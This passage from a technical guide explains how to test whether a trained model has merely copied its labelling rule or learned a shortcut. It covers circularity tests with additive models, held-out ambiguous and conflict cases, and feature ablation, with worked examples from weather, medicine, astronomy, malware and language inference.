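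Galal's checks are quick to run. One counts the values in a column that occur under only one label and calculates the share of rows they cover. Another trains a small decision tree on that column alone, producing a shortcut-only model. Developers have to read the columns as text, because loading them as numbers turns "0" and "0.0" into the same value. Galal also recommends including a very weak classifier, since a perfect score from a model too simple for the task suggests that an input contains the answer.

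Checking one column at a time will miss a rule that combines several inputs.

### The circularity test

Hagmann and Riezler address this in *False perfection in machine prediction* with what they call a circularity test. It uses generalized additive models (GAMs), which predict a label y by adding up a separate curve for each input:

g(expected value of y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

The fitting procedure learns the shape of every curve, while g is a fixed transformation that keeps predictions in the right range. For numerical labels, g can leave the predictions unchanged. Plotting a curve shows what its input contributes, and an input whose curve is flat at zero contributes nothing.

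The test measures fit by the share of deviance explained, D². Deviance measures how far a model falls short of a perfect fit, and

D² = 1 − (deviance of the model) / (deviance of a model that always predicts the average).

For numerical labels with normally distributed errors, deviance is proportional to the sum of squared errors, so D² equals R².

1. Fit a GAM to every possible subset of the candidate inputs.
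2. Find the subset with the highest D², which must be close to 100%. If several subsets tie, take the one whose model is simplest.
3. Fit a GAM to all the inputs together and check that the curves for inputs outside the chosen subset are flat at zero.

The last step separates inputs that define the label from inputs that only correlate with it. A correlated input can help predict the label on its own, but it adds nothing once the model has every input the rule uses. Hagmann and Riezler prove that, if a GAM can represent the rule, its curves for inputs the rule doesn't use shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

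The first test was on patent search, where the task is to find earlier patents relevant to a new application. The dataset's labels come from citations. An earlier patent scores 3 if it covers the same invention in another country, 2 if a patent examiner cited it, 1 if the inventor cited it, and 0 otherwise. The candidate inputs were these three citation facts and two measures of text similarity. The citation facts alone gave a D² of 100%. The text measures reached 62% without the citation facts, but their curves became completely flat when the citation facts were included.

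The second application was a score for liver failure, one of six organ scores doctors use to define sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The liver score depends only on thresholds for bilirubin, a waste product in the blood. In records from 620 intensive care patients, bilirubin alone gave a D² of 100%, and the steps in its curve matched the official thresholds. Four other measurements together gave a D² of 26% without bilirubin, but added nothing once the model included it.

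In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) repeated the liver test with slightly different inputs and added a label for sepsis as a whole. The table includes that result and one for a kidney score from both papers.

| Label | Inputs the test picked out | D² with those inputs alone | D² with only the other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
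| Patent relevance | Three kinds of citation | 100% | 62% |
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

### When the training data are unavailable

A hospital that buys a model may not have access to the training data. It can still run the model on its own cases, record the predictions, and apply the circularity test with the predictions in place of the labels. Hagmann and Riezler call the original model the teacher and the GAM fitted to its predictions the student. If the student can reproduce the predictions from bilirubin alone, and its curves for all other inputs are flat, the teacher probably learned the bilirubin rule.

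For patents, the teacher was a seven-layer neural network that separated relevant from irrelevant patents. It scored an F1 of 100% on 500 new searches. A student with the citation inputs reproduced its predictions with a D² of 100%, and the curves for text similarity were flat. When Hagmann and Riezler set the citation inputs to zero in the test data, the network's F1 fell to 0% because it no longer identified any relevant patents.

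A second network trained without citations reached 75.9%, so the text contained plenty of useful information that the first network had not used. The second network also served as a control, because a student fitted to its predictions showed strong contributions from text similarity. A third network, which had only the inventors' citations and the text, scored 83% and still relied partly on the text. Giving a model some of the rule's inputs can therefore lead it to copy the rule only partially.

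The results for the liver score are less clear. In the 2023 experiments, a network with bilirubin among its 43 inputs was 97% accurate, and a student model using bilirubin alone reproduced its predictions with a D² of 99%. When bilirubin was removed from the test data, the network predicted a score of 0 for almost everyone and was 76.3% accurate. A network trained without bilirubin was 76% accurate, about the same as always predicting 0. Hagmann and colleagues had good evidence that the first network copied the labelling rule, but much less evidence that it did so instead of learning a better way to predict the score.

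### What the circularity test can miss

With p candidate inputs, there are 2ᵖ − 1 non-empty subsets to test. Five inputs have 31, but the 43 inputs in the liver experiment have nearly 9 trillion. Hagmann and colleagues therefore tested only a few inputs that correlated strongly with the label or the prediction. This selection could miss an input that the rule uses rarely or only in combination with another, so developers should also include the inputs they found by tracing, even if their correlations are weak.

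A sum of separate curves also cannot represent every rule. The kidney score is the larger of two scores, one for creatinine and one for urine output, so the fit stopped at 95%. GAMs can include curves for pairs of inputs, which would help with such rules but make the search even larger. For the kidney score, Hagmann and Riezler report that the best student used urine output and bilirubin, which has no part in the score, but they conclude that the network had used creatinine and urine output. Either the paper contains a slip or the test selected a wrong input.

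The sepsis label shows that a test can miss part of a labelling rule when that part rarely changes the label in the dataset. The definition requires both a suspected infection and an organ-failure score of at least 2. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with infection had a lower score, so infection alone predicted the label almost perfectly, and the test missed the score. A model trained on these data could also rely on infection alone, and it would then raise false alarms in a hospital where more of the infected patients scored below 2.

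Label noise weakens the evidence further. Suppose positive and negative labels are equally common, and a fraction η of them flip at random after the rule has assigned them. Even a model that reproduces the rule exactly can then explain only (1 − 2η)² of the variance. If 10% of the labels flip, the limit is 64%, about the same as text similarity achieved on the patent data without access to the rule. Developers can therefore no longer rely on finding a D² near 100%, though the other inputs should still have flat curves if the flips are random.

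The test can miss duplicate inputs. If a dataset contains bilirubin in two units, either column reproduces the liver score, and the test will select only one because the other adds no information. If a developer removed only the selected column, the rule would still be fully recoverable from the other. Running the test again after each removal would find the remaining column.

Even a clear result on the labels shows only that a model could copy the rule. The film-review classifier in the previous section, for example, did not copy its rule completely. A student model fitted to a model's predictions gives more direct evidence of whether that model copied the rule, but only about the cases used in the comparison.

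### Finding an unsuspected shortcut in a time series

The circularity test needs a short list of inputs, which is a problem for time series, where every moment is a separate input. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, look instead for a single moment that has an unusually large influence on the trained model. For each training example, they compute the gradient of the loss at each time point, which measures how much a small change there would alter the model's error. They average these gradients over all the examples in a class and ignore the sign of the result. The score for the class is

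(largest average gradient at any time point) / (sum of the average gradients over all time points).

A high score means one moment dominates. The averaging comes before the sign is dropped, so influences that push different examples in opposite directions cancel out, while a shortcut that always pushes in the same direction remains.

To test the score, Ibarra and colleagues added a spike at the first time point of every positive training example in 40 public two-class datasets and left the test data unchanged. The spike clearly harmed the trained network in 24 of the datasets. On GunPoint, a dataset of recorded hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%.

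With a threshold of 0.15, the score flagged the altered class in 19 of those 24 datasets, or 79%. It raised no false alarms when the networks had trained on the original data, but it also flagged the unaltered class in 4 of the 24 altered datasets. The highest score on the original data was 0.146, just below the threshold. Ibarra and colleagues do not report choosing the threshold on separate datasets, so the false-alarm rate could well be higher elsewhere. The score also depends on the length of the series. A perfectly even spread gives 0.04 for 24 points and 0.007 for 150.

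An artificial spike at a fixed position is about the easiest shortcut for this method to find. The method might also detect a labelling rule that always uses the last measurement in a window. It could easily miss a rule that uses the average, or the highest reading whenever it occurs, because that rule's influence would be spread over many time points.

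## What do held-out ambiguous cases reveal?

A list of suspect inputs shows how a model could copy its labelling rule. Developers can test whether it has done so on ambiguous cases, which the rule does not label. The storm rule gives no label between 45 and 60 dBZ, so a model that has learned only the rule should forecast damage in that range no better than reflectivity alone would.

### How to run the test

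1. Write down the rule, and the range in which it abstains, before training any model.
2. Keep the ambiguous cases out of training.
3. Obtain independent labels for them from people or measurements that use neither the rule's output nor the model's.
4. Score the model, a shortcut-only model and, if possible, human experts on the same cases.

Changing the labelling rule after seeing results also changes which cases count as ambiguous. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, labels an app as malware if enough antivirus engines flag it. The paper compares thresholds from one engine to eight by training a classifier on a version of the dataset for each. It recommends a threshold of four because of how well the classifier performed, so the labelling rule depends on the model. Choosing a threshold this way favours labels that are easy to predict from the inputs, which may not be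 the labels that best separate malware from harmless apps.

Withholding ambiguous cases often takes no extra work, since developers tend to drop them from training anyway. But *WRENCH* (2021), a benchmark for weak supervision, recommends training on them, because a method that did so performed well. Developers who take that advice should first set aside a random sample of ambiguous cases for testing. If the labelling rule has a single threshold and never abstains, developers can withhold the cases closest to the threshold.

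The test has to include the ambiguous cases that were withheld from training. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) used radiologists' ratings of lung nodules from 1 (probably harmless) to 5 (probably cancer), and excluded every rating of 3 from the experiment. According to the paper, excluding them does not make the model more reliable in practice, where doctors still have to deal with indeterminate nodules.

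*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) uses blind labelling to test a set of rules that flags faults in the records of AI agents extracting data from datasheets. An annotator who had no part in developing the rules, and could not see their output, judged 30 records and abstained on three. The rules matched 24 of the other 27 judgements, or 89%. This figure overstates how well the rules detect faults, because the annotator found nothing wrong with 21 of the records, and the rules missed three of the six that the annotator judged faulty.

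Independent labels may also exist only for cases that somebody chose to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted ACR TI-RADS and Bethesda-like Risk Prediction for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* started with 93 nodules whose needle biopsies were inconclusive. Surgeons removed 58 of them, and 52 had a usable diagnosis from the removed tissue. The study tested AI on ultrasound images, and suspicious ultrasound features were one reason for operating, so the labelled nodules probably looked different on ultrasound from the other inconclusive ones. Developers can avoid this bias by getting independent labels for a random sample of ambiguous cases, where feasible.

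### Why chance is the wrong baseline

Guessing gets about half of a balanced test set right, but a model that uses only the shortcut feature, reflectivity, may do considerably better because damage is probably more common in storms at 59 dBZ than in storms at 46 dBZ, even though the rule treats them the same way. Beating chance in the ambiguous range therefore doesn't show that a model uses anything besides reflectivity.

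*Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's AI system for finding cancerous lung nodules on CT scans. The system had an AUROC of 0.98. Nodule diameter alone reached 0.83 and volume alone 0.88, so a model that had learned only volume would score well above the chance level of 0.5. Testing on cases with a narrow range of the suspected feature makes that feature less useful as a shortcut. Among patients whose largest nodule measured 4 to 10 mm, the system still scored 0.96, compared with 0.77 for radiologists, although only 11 of those patients had cancer.

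The baseline also needs a fair cut-off. The weakly labelled data used to train a shortcut-only model contains no storms in the gap, so cut-offs of 47 and 58 dBZ fit that data equally well. A full model could be more accurate than the baseline just because its cut-off happened to be better. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how each model ranks the storms. Developers who want to compare accuracies can instead set both models' cut-offs using independent labels from a separate group of ambiguous storms.

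### Two storm models

Suppose the weather service surveys more storms between 45 and 60 dBZ and selects 100 that did damage and 100 that did not. It also collects 80 conflict storms, on which the rule and the damage survey disagree. It then tests two models and a shortcut-only model that uses reflectivity. The numbers are invented, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Model A | Model B | Reflectivity alone |
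|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 200 ambiguous storms | 104, or 52% (45–59%) | 150, or 75% (69–80%) | 104, or 52% (45–59%) |
| Follows the rule on 80 conflict storms | 74, or 92.5% (85–97%) | 28, or 35% (25–46%) | 80, or 100% |

These are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the textbook formula when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. For an observed proportion p among n cases, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

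Model A does no better in the gap than reflectivity alone, but the two may still make different forecasts. Two models that each get 104 of 200 storms right could agree on all 200 or on as few as 8, so developers have to compare the forecasts storm by storm.

The same applies to model B. Suppose that B and the reflectivity model are both right on 80 storms and both wrong on 26, that only B is right on 70, and that only the reflectivity model is right on 24. The 106 storms on which both succeed or both fail don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses the other 94. If the two models were equally accurate, each would be the correct one on about 47 of them, and the test statistic is

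(70 − 24) / √(70 + 24) = 4.7.

A value that far from zero would arise by chance about twice in a million tests. If d is the share of storms on which exactly one model is right and g is the difference in accuracy, the 95% interval for the difference is

g ± 1.96 √((d − g²)/n).

For model B, d is 0.47 and g is 0.23, so the interval for its advantage runs from 14 to 32 percentage points. For model A, g is zero. If A and the reflectivity model gave different forecasts for only 4 of the 200 storms, the interval would run from −2 to +2 points, which is good evidence that A adds almost nothing in the gap. If they differed on 100 storms, it would run from −10 to +10 points, which is too wide to show whether A adds anything there.

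To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of g at the usual 5% significance level, developers need roughly

n = 7.85 d/g²

storms, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A ten-point gap takes about 370 storms if d is 0.47, but only about 160 if d is 0.2. With 200 storms and d at 0.47, the smallest gap they could reliably detect is about 14 points.

These calculations assume that the storms are independent, but storms on the same day share much of their weather. Suppose the 200 storms came from 20 days, with ten on each, and a model's results on storms from the same day had a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the 200 storms would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones. Developers can allow for this by resampling whole days when they calculate the interval.

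### What conflict cases add

A model that relies on reflectivity would get about 100 of the ambiguous storms right, but so would a model that has learned nothing and guesses at random. The 80 conflict storms do distinguish the two, because random guesses would follow the rule on about 40 of them, whereas model A follows it on 74.

A model can also do well on ambiguous cases but badly on conflict cases, because it can forecast well in the gap and still follow the rule everywhere else. Its results would resemble model B's on the ambiguous storms and model A's on the conflict storms. Developers who plan to use the model on every storm therefore need both tests.

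Conflict cases are harder to collect. In the original survey, 110 of the 700 storms that the rule labelled were conflict cases, so finding 80 would mean surveying about 510 labelled storms. Conflict cases may also be atypical. Dry microbursts probably account for many of the damaging storms below 45 dBZ, and a model could fail on them because it has never learned to recognise them.

Developers can identify a conflict case only after they know the outcome. Suppose that nothing measurable beforehand could separate the 130 damaging storms above 60 dBZ from the 70 harmless ones. The best possible forecast for each storm would then be a 65% chance of damage, which would agree with the rule on all 70 conflict storms even if the forecaster had not copied it. It therefore helps to compare the model's scores for those 70 storms with its scores for the other 130. All 200 have the same weak label, so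 a pure copy of the rule would score them alike, while a model that had learned more about damage would tend to score the 130 higher. The shortcut-only model is still the right baseline, because damage may be more common at 70 dBZ than at 61, and a model that used only reflectivity could then also score the damaging storms higher.

Malware provides natural conflict cases. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. At least 30 days later, enough products detected them to justify a malicious label. A classifier trained on 2.6 million other files had an AUROC of 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.954 when these initially missed files replaced the malicious files in that set. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much further, from 0.997 to 0.57. Part of that fall is due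 to the lower share of malicious files, which was about 2% in the harder test and half in the ordinary one. Random guessing would score about 0.02 on the harder test and 0.5 on the ordinary one.

The missed files are conflict cases only relative to the first scan. Joyce and colleagues took their training labels from later scans, and the corrected labels came from the same group of antivirus products. They also discarded every file that was neither clearly malicious nor clearly benign, so the dataset can't show how the classifier handles those. *AndroTruth* (2025) has more independent labels because it takes its Android malware from technical experts' reports. Some samples from the Gigabud family had no antivirus detections.

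Researchers can also construct cases in which two features conflict, as described earlier. The best-known examples are images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. In 2019 tests, classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection mostly labelled such images by texture, while people mostly labelled them by shape. Researchers usually concluded that the classifiers depended on texture.

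Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that when two features conflict, one can determine the model's answer because it is more conspicuous, even if the model depends on it less in ordinary images. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture in ordinary photographs, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also distinguishes a model's dependence on a feature in ordinary use from what a conflict test measures, which is whether that feature dominates when it disagrees with another.

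The images were also faulty. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 88 people tried to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.98 and 0.80 with clearer images that the team made. Kim and colleagues also criticise reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, because a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

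Natural conflict cases avoid most of these problems. If a developer edited a storm record to combine a reflectivity of 65 dBZ with calm, dry air, the model's answer would be hard to interpret because such a storm may never occur.

### Results from real ambiguous cases

HER2 testing in breast cancer comes close to the ideal design. Some tumours produce too much of the protein HER2, and doctors treat those with drugs that target it. Pathologists stain a tissue sample for the protein and score the stain. A score of 3+ is positive, 0 or 1+ is negative, and 2+ is equivocal. For an equivocal tumour, the laboratory counts copies of the HER2 gene using in situ hybridisation (ISH). The stain score works like a labelling rule that abstains at 2+, and ISH supplies an independent label for those cases.

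Several groups have trained models to predict HER2 status from routine tissue slides, which don't have the HER2 stain. In *HER2 and FISH Status Prediction in Breast Biopsy H&E-Stained Images* (2024), Sekhar, Patil and colleagues trained a model on 160 positive and negative slides and tested it on 44 equivocal ones. The AUROC was 0.81, slightly below the 0.85 in their main test.

In *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained a model on 490 slides, leaving out patients whose recorded HER2 status was equivocal. The exclusion was incomplete, since 25 of the 156 positive slides had a stain score of 2+. They then tested the model on slides from HEROHE, a public competition on predicting HER2 status. The AUROC was 0.76 on 85 equivocal tumours, 32 of which had extra copies of the HER2 gene, and 0.75 on all 150 test slides. The model therefore did about as well on equivocal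 tumours as on the whole set, though with so few tumours a 95% interval around 0.76 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.87.

Tran and Dang also found a shortcut in their own training data. They had selected the smallest files first within each class, which left the negative slides with a median of 87 mm² of tissue, against 134 mm² for the positive slides. They estimate that this cue added about 0.04 to the AUROC at another hospital, where positive slides also had slightly more tissue. On the equivocal tumours, a model trained on slides matched for tissue size scored 0.71, and models trained on larger, more representative sets scored between 0.60 and 0.71. They conclude that tissue size explains little of the original model's advantage on these tumours. Scoring the same 85 tumours by tissue size alone would have tested this more directly.

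Astronomers have similar ambiguous cases. Blazars are galaxies with a jet pointing almost straight at Earth, and astronomers sort them into two classes, flat-spectrum radio quasars and BL Lac objects, by the emission lines in their visible light. In *Classification of Fermi Blazars of Uncertain Type Using Positive-Unlabelled Machine Learning*, Akbar, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied classifiers based on gamma-ray measurements to 1,623 blazars without a conclusive visible-light spectrum. They included the uncertain blazars in training as unlabelled examples, but scored each one with models that had not trained on it. Where spectra or later catalogue entries established the class, 84% to 100% of the BL Lac classifications and 58% to 83% of the quasar classifications were correct, depending on the sample.

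These percentages cover only blazars that the method placed in exactly one class. It put 577 in neither and 12 in both, together 36% of the total. The blazars that astronomers had followed up were also not typical of the rest. Akbar and colleagues reject using agreement with other models trained on the same measurements as a substitute for independent labels. Such agreement shows that the measurements separate the known classes, but not that the new classifications are right.

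Astronomers have studied some parts of the sky more thoroughly than others, so a blazar's position can help predict whether it has a known class. When Akbar and colleagues removed position from the inputs, accuracy on blazars of known class did not fall, but the lists of candidates gained 107 uncertain blazars and lost 30. They consider this consistent with position acting as a shortcut, which a held-out test on the labelled blazars would not have revealed.

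The contrast was much starker in a search for planets outside the solar system. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular dimming of a star as a planet passes in front of it. Pairs of stars that eclipse each other can look similar. The detector had an AUROC of 0.97 when separating planets from catalogued pairs of these stars, but only 0.50 when separating the same planets from false alarms that had looked enough like planets for astronomers to investigate. With only 19 of these false alarms, the 95% interval extends at least 13 points either way, but even its upper end is far below 0.97. The paper also reports that using the test cases to decide when to stop training raised the AUROC by 0.04, so developers should not use their ambiguous cases for this decision.

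### Other reasons a model might fail

Ambiguous cases may simply be harder for any model. *Artificial Intelligence in Thyroid Cytopathology*, a review, describes a classifier with an AUROC of up to 0.98 on clear categories of thyroid biopsy, while studies of indeterminate nodules average about 0.85. A drop of that size is not by itself evidence of a shortcut, so the test compares the model with a baseline and with people on the same cases, rather than with its own score on easier ones. If experts with the same inputs got 75% of the ambiguous storms right, the inputs would contain information that model A had failed to use. If they got only 52%, as model A did, there might be nothing more to find in the inputs.

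The difficulty of ambiguous cases also depends on the training data. *HEROHE Challenge* (2021) reports that one team's model had an F1 score of 0.68 on the whole test set but 0.79 on the equivocal tumours. The organisers attribute this to the large share of equivocal cases in both the training and test data. Class balance doesn't explain the higher score, because 38% of the equivocal tumours in the test set were positive, compared with 40% overall.

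Experts often disagree about borderline cases. Tran and Dang cite a study in which 18 pathologists scored the same slides and reached only 26% concordance on whether a stain was 0 or 1+. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (*Is one annotation enough?*, 2022) assembled ten image datasets with repeated annotations. The average share of an image's annotations that matched its most common answer ranged from 65% to 95% across the datasets. They recommend keeping the full spread of answers as the label. If six of ten experts call a case positive, the label becomes 0.6, and a model scores well for predicting a probability of 0.6. Where a physical measurement exists, such as a gene count or a damage survey, it is usually better than a vote.

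Agreement among experts can also be misleading if they all use the same rule. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) trained an AI system to judge the urgency of eye complaints using a table of rules, and tested it on 201 Reddit posts by patients. The authors reviewed only the 25 labels that their workflow had flagged and kept the other 176 by default. Language models that had been given the rules helped with the review, and the same 201 cases had already influenced the rules. The authors accept that agreement with these labels shows how well the system follows the rules, and they don't claim that the rules are medically correct. Storm surveys could have the same problem if surveyors saw the radar images first or visited only places with a strong radar signal.

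Developers sometimes choose the cases on which the model is least confident as the ambiguous ones, which biases the comparison. In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, Barnes and Barnes (2021) trained networks on artificial climate data and found that accuracy rose as they discarded the least confident predictions, so the discarded cases had a higher error rate than the rest. Suppose that two models are each 80% accurate overall but only 55% accurate on their own least confident cases, and that their errors are unrelated. On the first model's least confident cases, the first model would score 55% and the second about 80%. Using the labelling rule's threshold to choose the cases avoids this bias.

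Poor extrapolation is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. A model trained on clear cases may do badly on unclear ones because they differ from anything in its training data, even if it has learned no shortcut. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,068 of them, the records showed whether they recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment, or another fatal complication had occurred, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts reviewed each of these 1,429 patients and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

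Shen and colleagues trained one network only on the known outcomes and trained others to match the experts' estimates as well. Each score comes from patients the network had not trained on. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| | Known outcomes only | Strongly matched to experts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Brier score, known outcomes | 0.116 | 0.407 |
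| Average distance from experts' estimates, uncertain patients | 0.410 | 0.053 |

The first network predicted far higher chances of recovery for patients with uncertain outcomes than the experts did. It may not have used a shortcut. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% had recovered, so a network trained only on them could reasonably predict high chances of recovery for others. AUROC on the known outcomes did not reveal the problem.

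The second network is not clearly better. It came close to the experts' estimates partly by giving almost everyone a low probability, and its Brier score on known outcomes is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time. The experts' estimates are also judgements, not outcomes, and may reflect the same pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. If so, matching them would reproduce part of the labelling mechanism.

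To test whether a storm model relies on reflectivity, developers can group the ambiguous storms into narrow reflectivity bands, perhaps 2 dBZ wide, and check how much the model's scores vary within each band. A model that relies on reflectivity will give nearly the same score to every storm in a band, regardless of their winds. If a model extrapolates badly for some other reason, its scores may vary widely within a band and still fail to track the damage.

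## What does removing the suspected feature show?

Developers can also test a model by changing its inputs instead of choosing special cases. With reflectivity as the suspected feature, they can run three experiments:

- **Shortcut-only model.** The accuracy of a model trained on reflectivity alone shows whether reflectivity is enough to match the full model.
- **Test-time ablation.** The fall in accuracy after scrambling reflectivity in the test data shows whether this particular model uses it.
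- **Retraining ablation.** The accuracy of a new model trained without reflectivity shows whether the other inputs carry enough information to forecast damage.

Let m be the trained model, m′ a model trained without the feature, and ℓ a penalty for disagreeing with the independent label y. Write x for a case's inputs, x̃ for the same inputs with the feature scrambled, and x′ for the inputs without the feature. The two ablations then measure

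test-time effect = average of ℓ(m(x̃), y) − ℓ(m(x), y)

retraining effect = average of ℓ(m′(x′), y) − ℓ(m(x), y).

*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives both definitions and calls the retraining version "leave one covariate out". Its test-time version scrambles the feature while preserving its relationship with the other inputs.

### The storm model without reflectivity

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weather service surveys a later season and selects 500 damaging storms and 500 harmless ones, so guessing would score 50%. The labelling rule labels 700 of these storms, 525 of them correctly.

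| | Agrees with damage surveys (1,000 storms) | Agrees with the rule (700 labelled storms) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70% | 97% |
| Reflectivity only | 68% | 100% |
| Reflectivity shuffled at test time | 54% | 54% |
| Retrained without reflectivity | 73% | 71% |

Reflectivity alone scores within two points of the intact model against the damage surveys, so the intact model gains little from its other inputs. Shuffling reflectivity lowers the intact model's score by 16 points, so the model depends on it. But a new model trained without reflectivity scores at least as well as the intact model, so wind speed, temperature and humidity contained plenty of information about damage that the intact model had not used. Together, these results are strong evidence that the intact model mostly learned the labelling rule.

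No single result would have been enough. Scrambling one input would also reduce the accuracy of a model that made good use of all of them, and the new model's 73% is not by itself evidence of how the old one worked.

The three-point improvement is also uncertain. If exactly one of the two models is right on 35% of the storms, the formula from the previous section gives a 95% interval from −0.7 to +6.7 points. The developers can't be sure the new model is better, but they can be fairly confident that dropping reflectivity didn't lower accuracy by a full point. They should also train each model several times, since the result may vary from run to run.

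The 54% is easy to misread as the accuracy that the intact model gets from its other inputs. Shuffling gives most storms a wrong reflectivity, which can override a correct forecast based on wind. A pure copy of the rule would fall to 50% on this test set. More generally, if a fraction b of the storms do damage and a model forecasts damage for a fraction s of them, without any information about which, its expected accuracy is

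bs + (1 − b)(1 − s).

In the original survey, 26% of the storms did damage. A copy of the rule that forecast damage for 35% of all the storms would still score 57% after shuffling, so developers should compare the shuffled score with 57% instead of 50%.

Scoring against the weak labels would probably lead them to keep reflectivity instead, because retraining without it appears to lower accuracy by 26 points. The retrained model contradicts the rule on 205 of the labelled storms but is right about 100 of those, so across all the labelled storms it is almost as accurate as the rule (520 correct forecasts against 525). Its advantage comes from the 300 ambiguous storms that the weak-label test leaves out, where it gets 210 right and reflectivity alone gets 155. Test-time ablation scored against weak labels still reveals the original model's dependence on reflectivity, but it can't show whether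 that dependence makes the forecasts worse.

### Reading the results together

The table gives the most likely explanation for some common combinations, with all accuracies measured against independent labels.

| Feature alone | Shuffled at test time | Retrained without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to intact model | Large fall | No fall | The model depends on the feature, although other inputs could replace it |
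| Close to intact model | Large fall | Large fall | The model depends on the feature and may have had nothing better to learn from |
| Close to intact model | Little change | No fall | The feature would have been enough, but this model uses other inputs, possibly including stand-ins for it |
| Well below intact model | Large fall | Large fall | The model combines the feature with others, and the feature probably adds real information |
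| Near guessing | Little change | No fall | There is no sign that the model depends on this feature by itself |

A large fall in performance after retraining without the feature is particularly hard to interpret in weak supervision, because the new model still trains on the rule's labels. The remaining inputs may be uninformative, or they may be informative but the model may not learn to use them from the weak labels. Training a model without the feature on some independent labels would help distinguish these explanations.

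Researchers in natural language inference have debated for years what a shortcut-only model can establish. In this task, a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a large dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs, models that see only the hypothesis do far better than guessing. Many researchers took this as evidence that models trained on the full pairs also ignore the premise.

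Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their hypothesis-only model was 70% accurate on SNLI, and a model given both sentences was 91% accurate. They then chose examples that a simple model could answer and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. In one example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made the hypothesis that she was riding in a desert true. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before.

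The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, so it was clearly using the premise, although it scored only 42% when the edit changed the answer from neutral to implied. A high score from a shortcut-only model is therefore a reason to run an ablation, but it can't replace one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and found that some full models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset.

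A classifier may still depend on a shortcut even if a model trained only on the suspected shortcut performs poorly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, planted one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. A model given both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, even though a model given only one could learn nothing from the code words.

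A milder version also appears in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The word "camera", for example, helped the model label a hypothesis about a crying boy as false, apparently because children in the training examples tend to smile at cameras. Similarly, if a storm rule used both reflectivity and storm height, a fair shortcut-only model would need both inputs.

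### Deleting the feature or setting it to zero

Most models expect a fixed set of inputs, so deleting a column usually means training a new model. Text is more flexible because developers can take words out without retraining.

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, did this with a real labelling rule. The rule assigned each document a topic according to "seed words" such as "windows" for computing. It therefore labelled a post about power windows and other car options as a computing post. Dong and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on these labels and used its confidence to select the half most likely to be correct. They then trained a final classifier on the selected labels.

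With the seed words left in, the first classifier had high confidence in wrong labels as well as right ones. Deleting the seed words before training made its confidence a much better guide to which labels were right. On a set of posts from internet newsgroups, training on all the rule's labels gave a final accuracy of 80.1%. Using the classifier's confidence to select labels after seed deletion raised this to 86.4%, and perfect selection would have given 90.6%. Part of that improvement could come from discarding half the labels, but selecting the same number without deleting any words gave much worse results on some datasets.

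Dong and colleagues also created random labelling errors at the same rates as the rule's errors. The classifier's confidence was then reliable even without deletion, so the problem came from the text containing the words that had caused the wrong labels, not from the number of wrong labels. The study is not a pure retraining ablation, because the classifier trained without seed words was used to choose labels for another classifier. It is still good evidence that removing a rule's own input can improve accuracy on the true labels.

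Setting a feature to zero is easier because the model doesn't need retraining, but zero is often a meaningful value. A reflectivity of 0 dBZ is a very weak echo, so a model that follows the rule would forecast no damage for every storm. On the original survey, that forecast would be right 74% of the time, and the developers might conclude that the model hardly depended on reflectivity. Zero had the opposite effect on the patent network described earlier, because there it meant that nobody had cited the patent.

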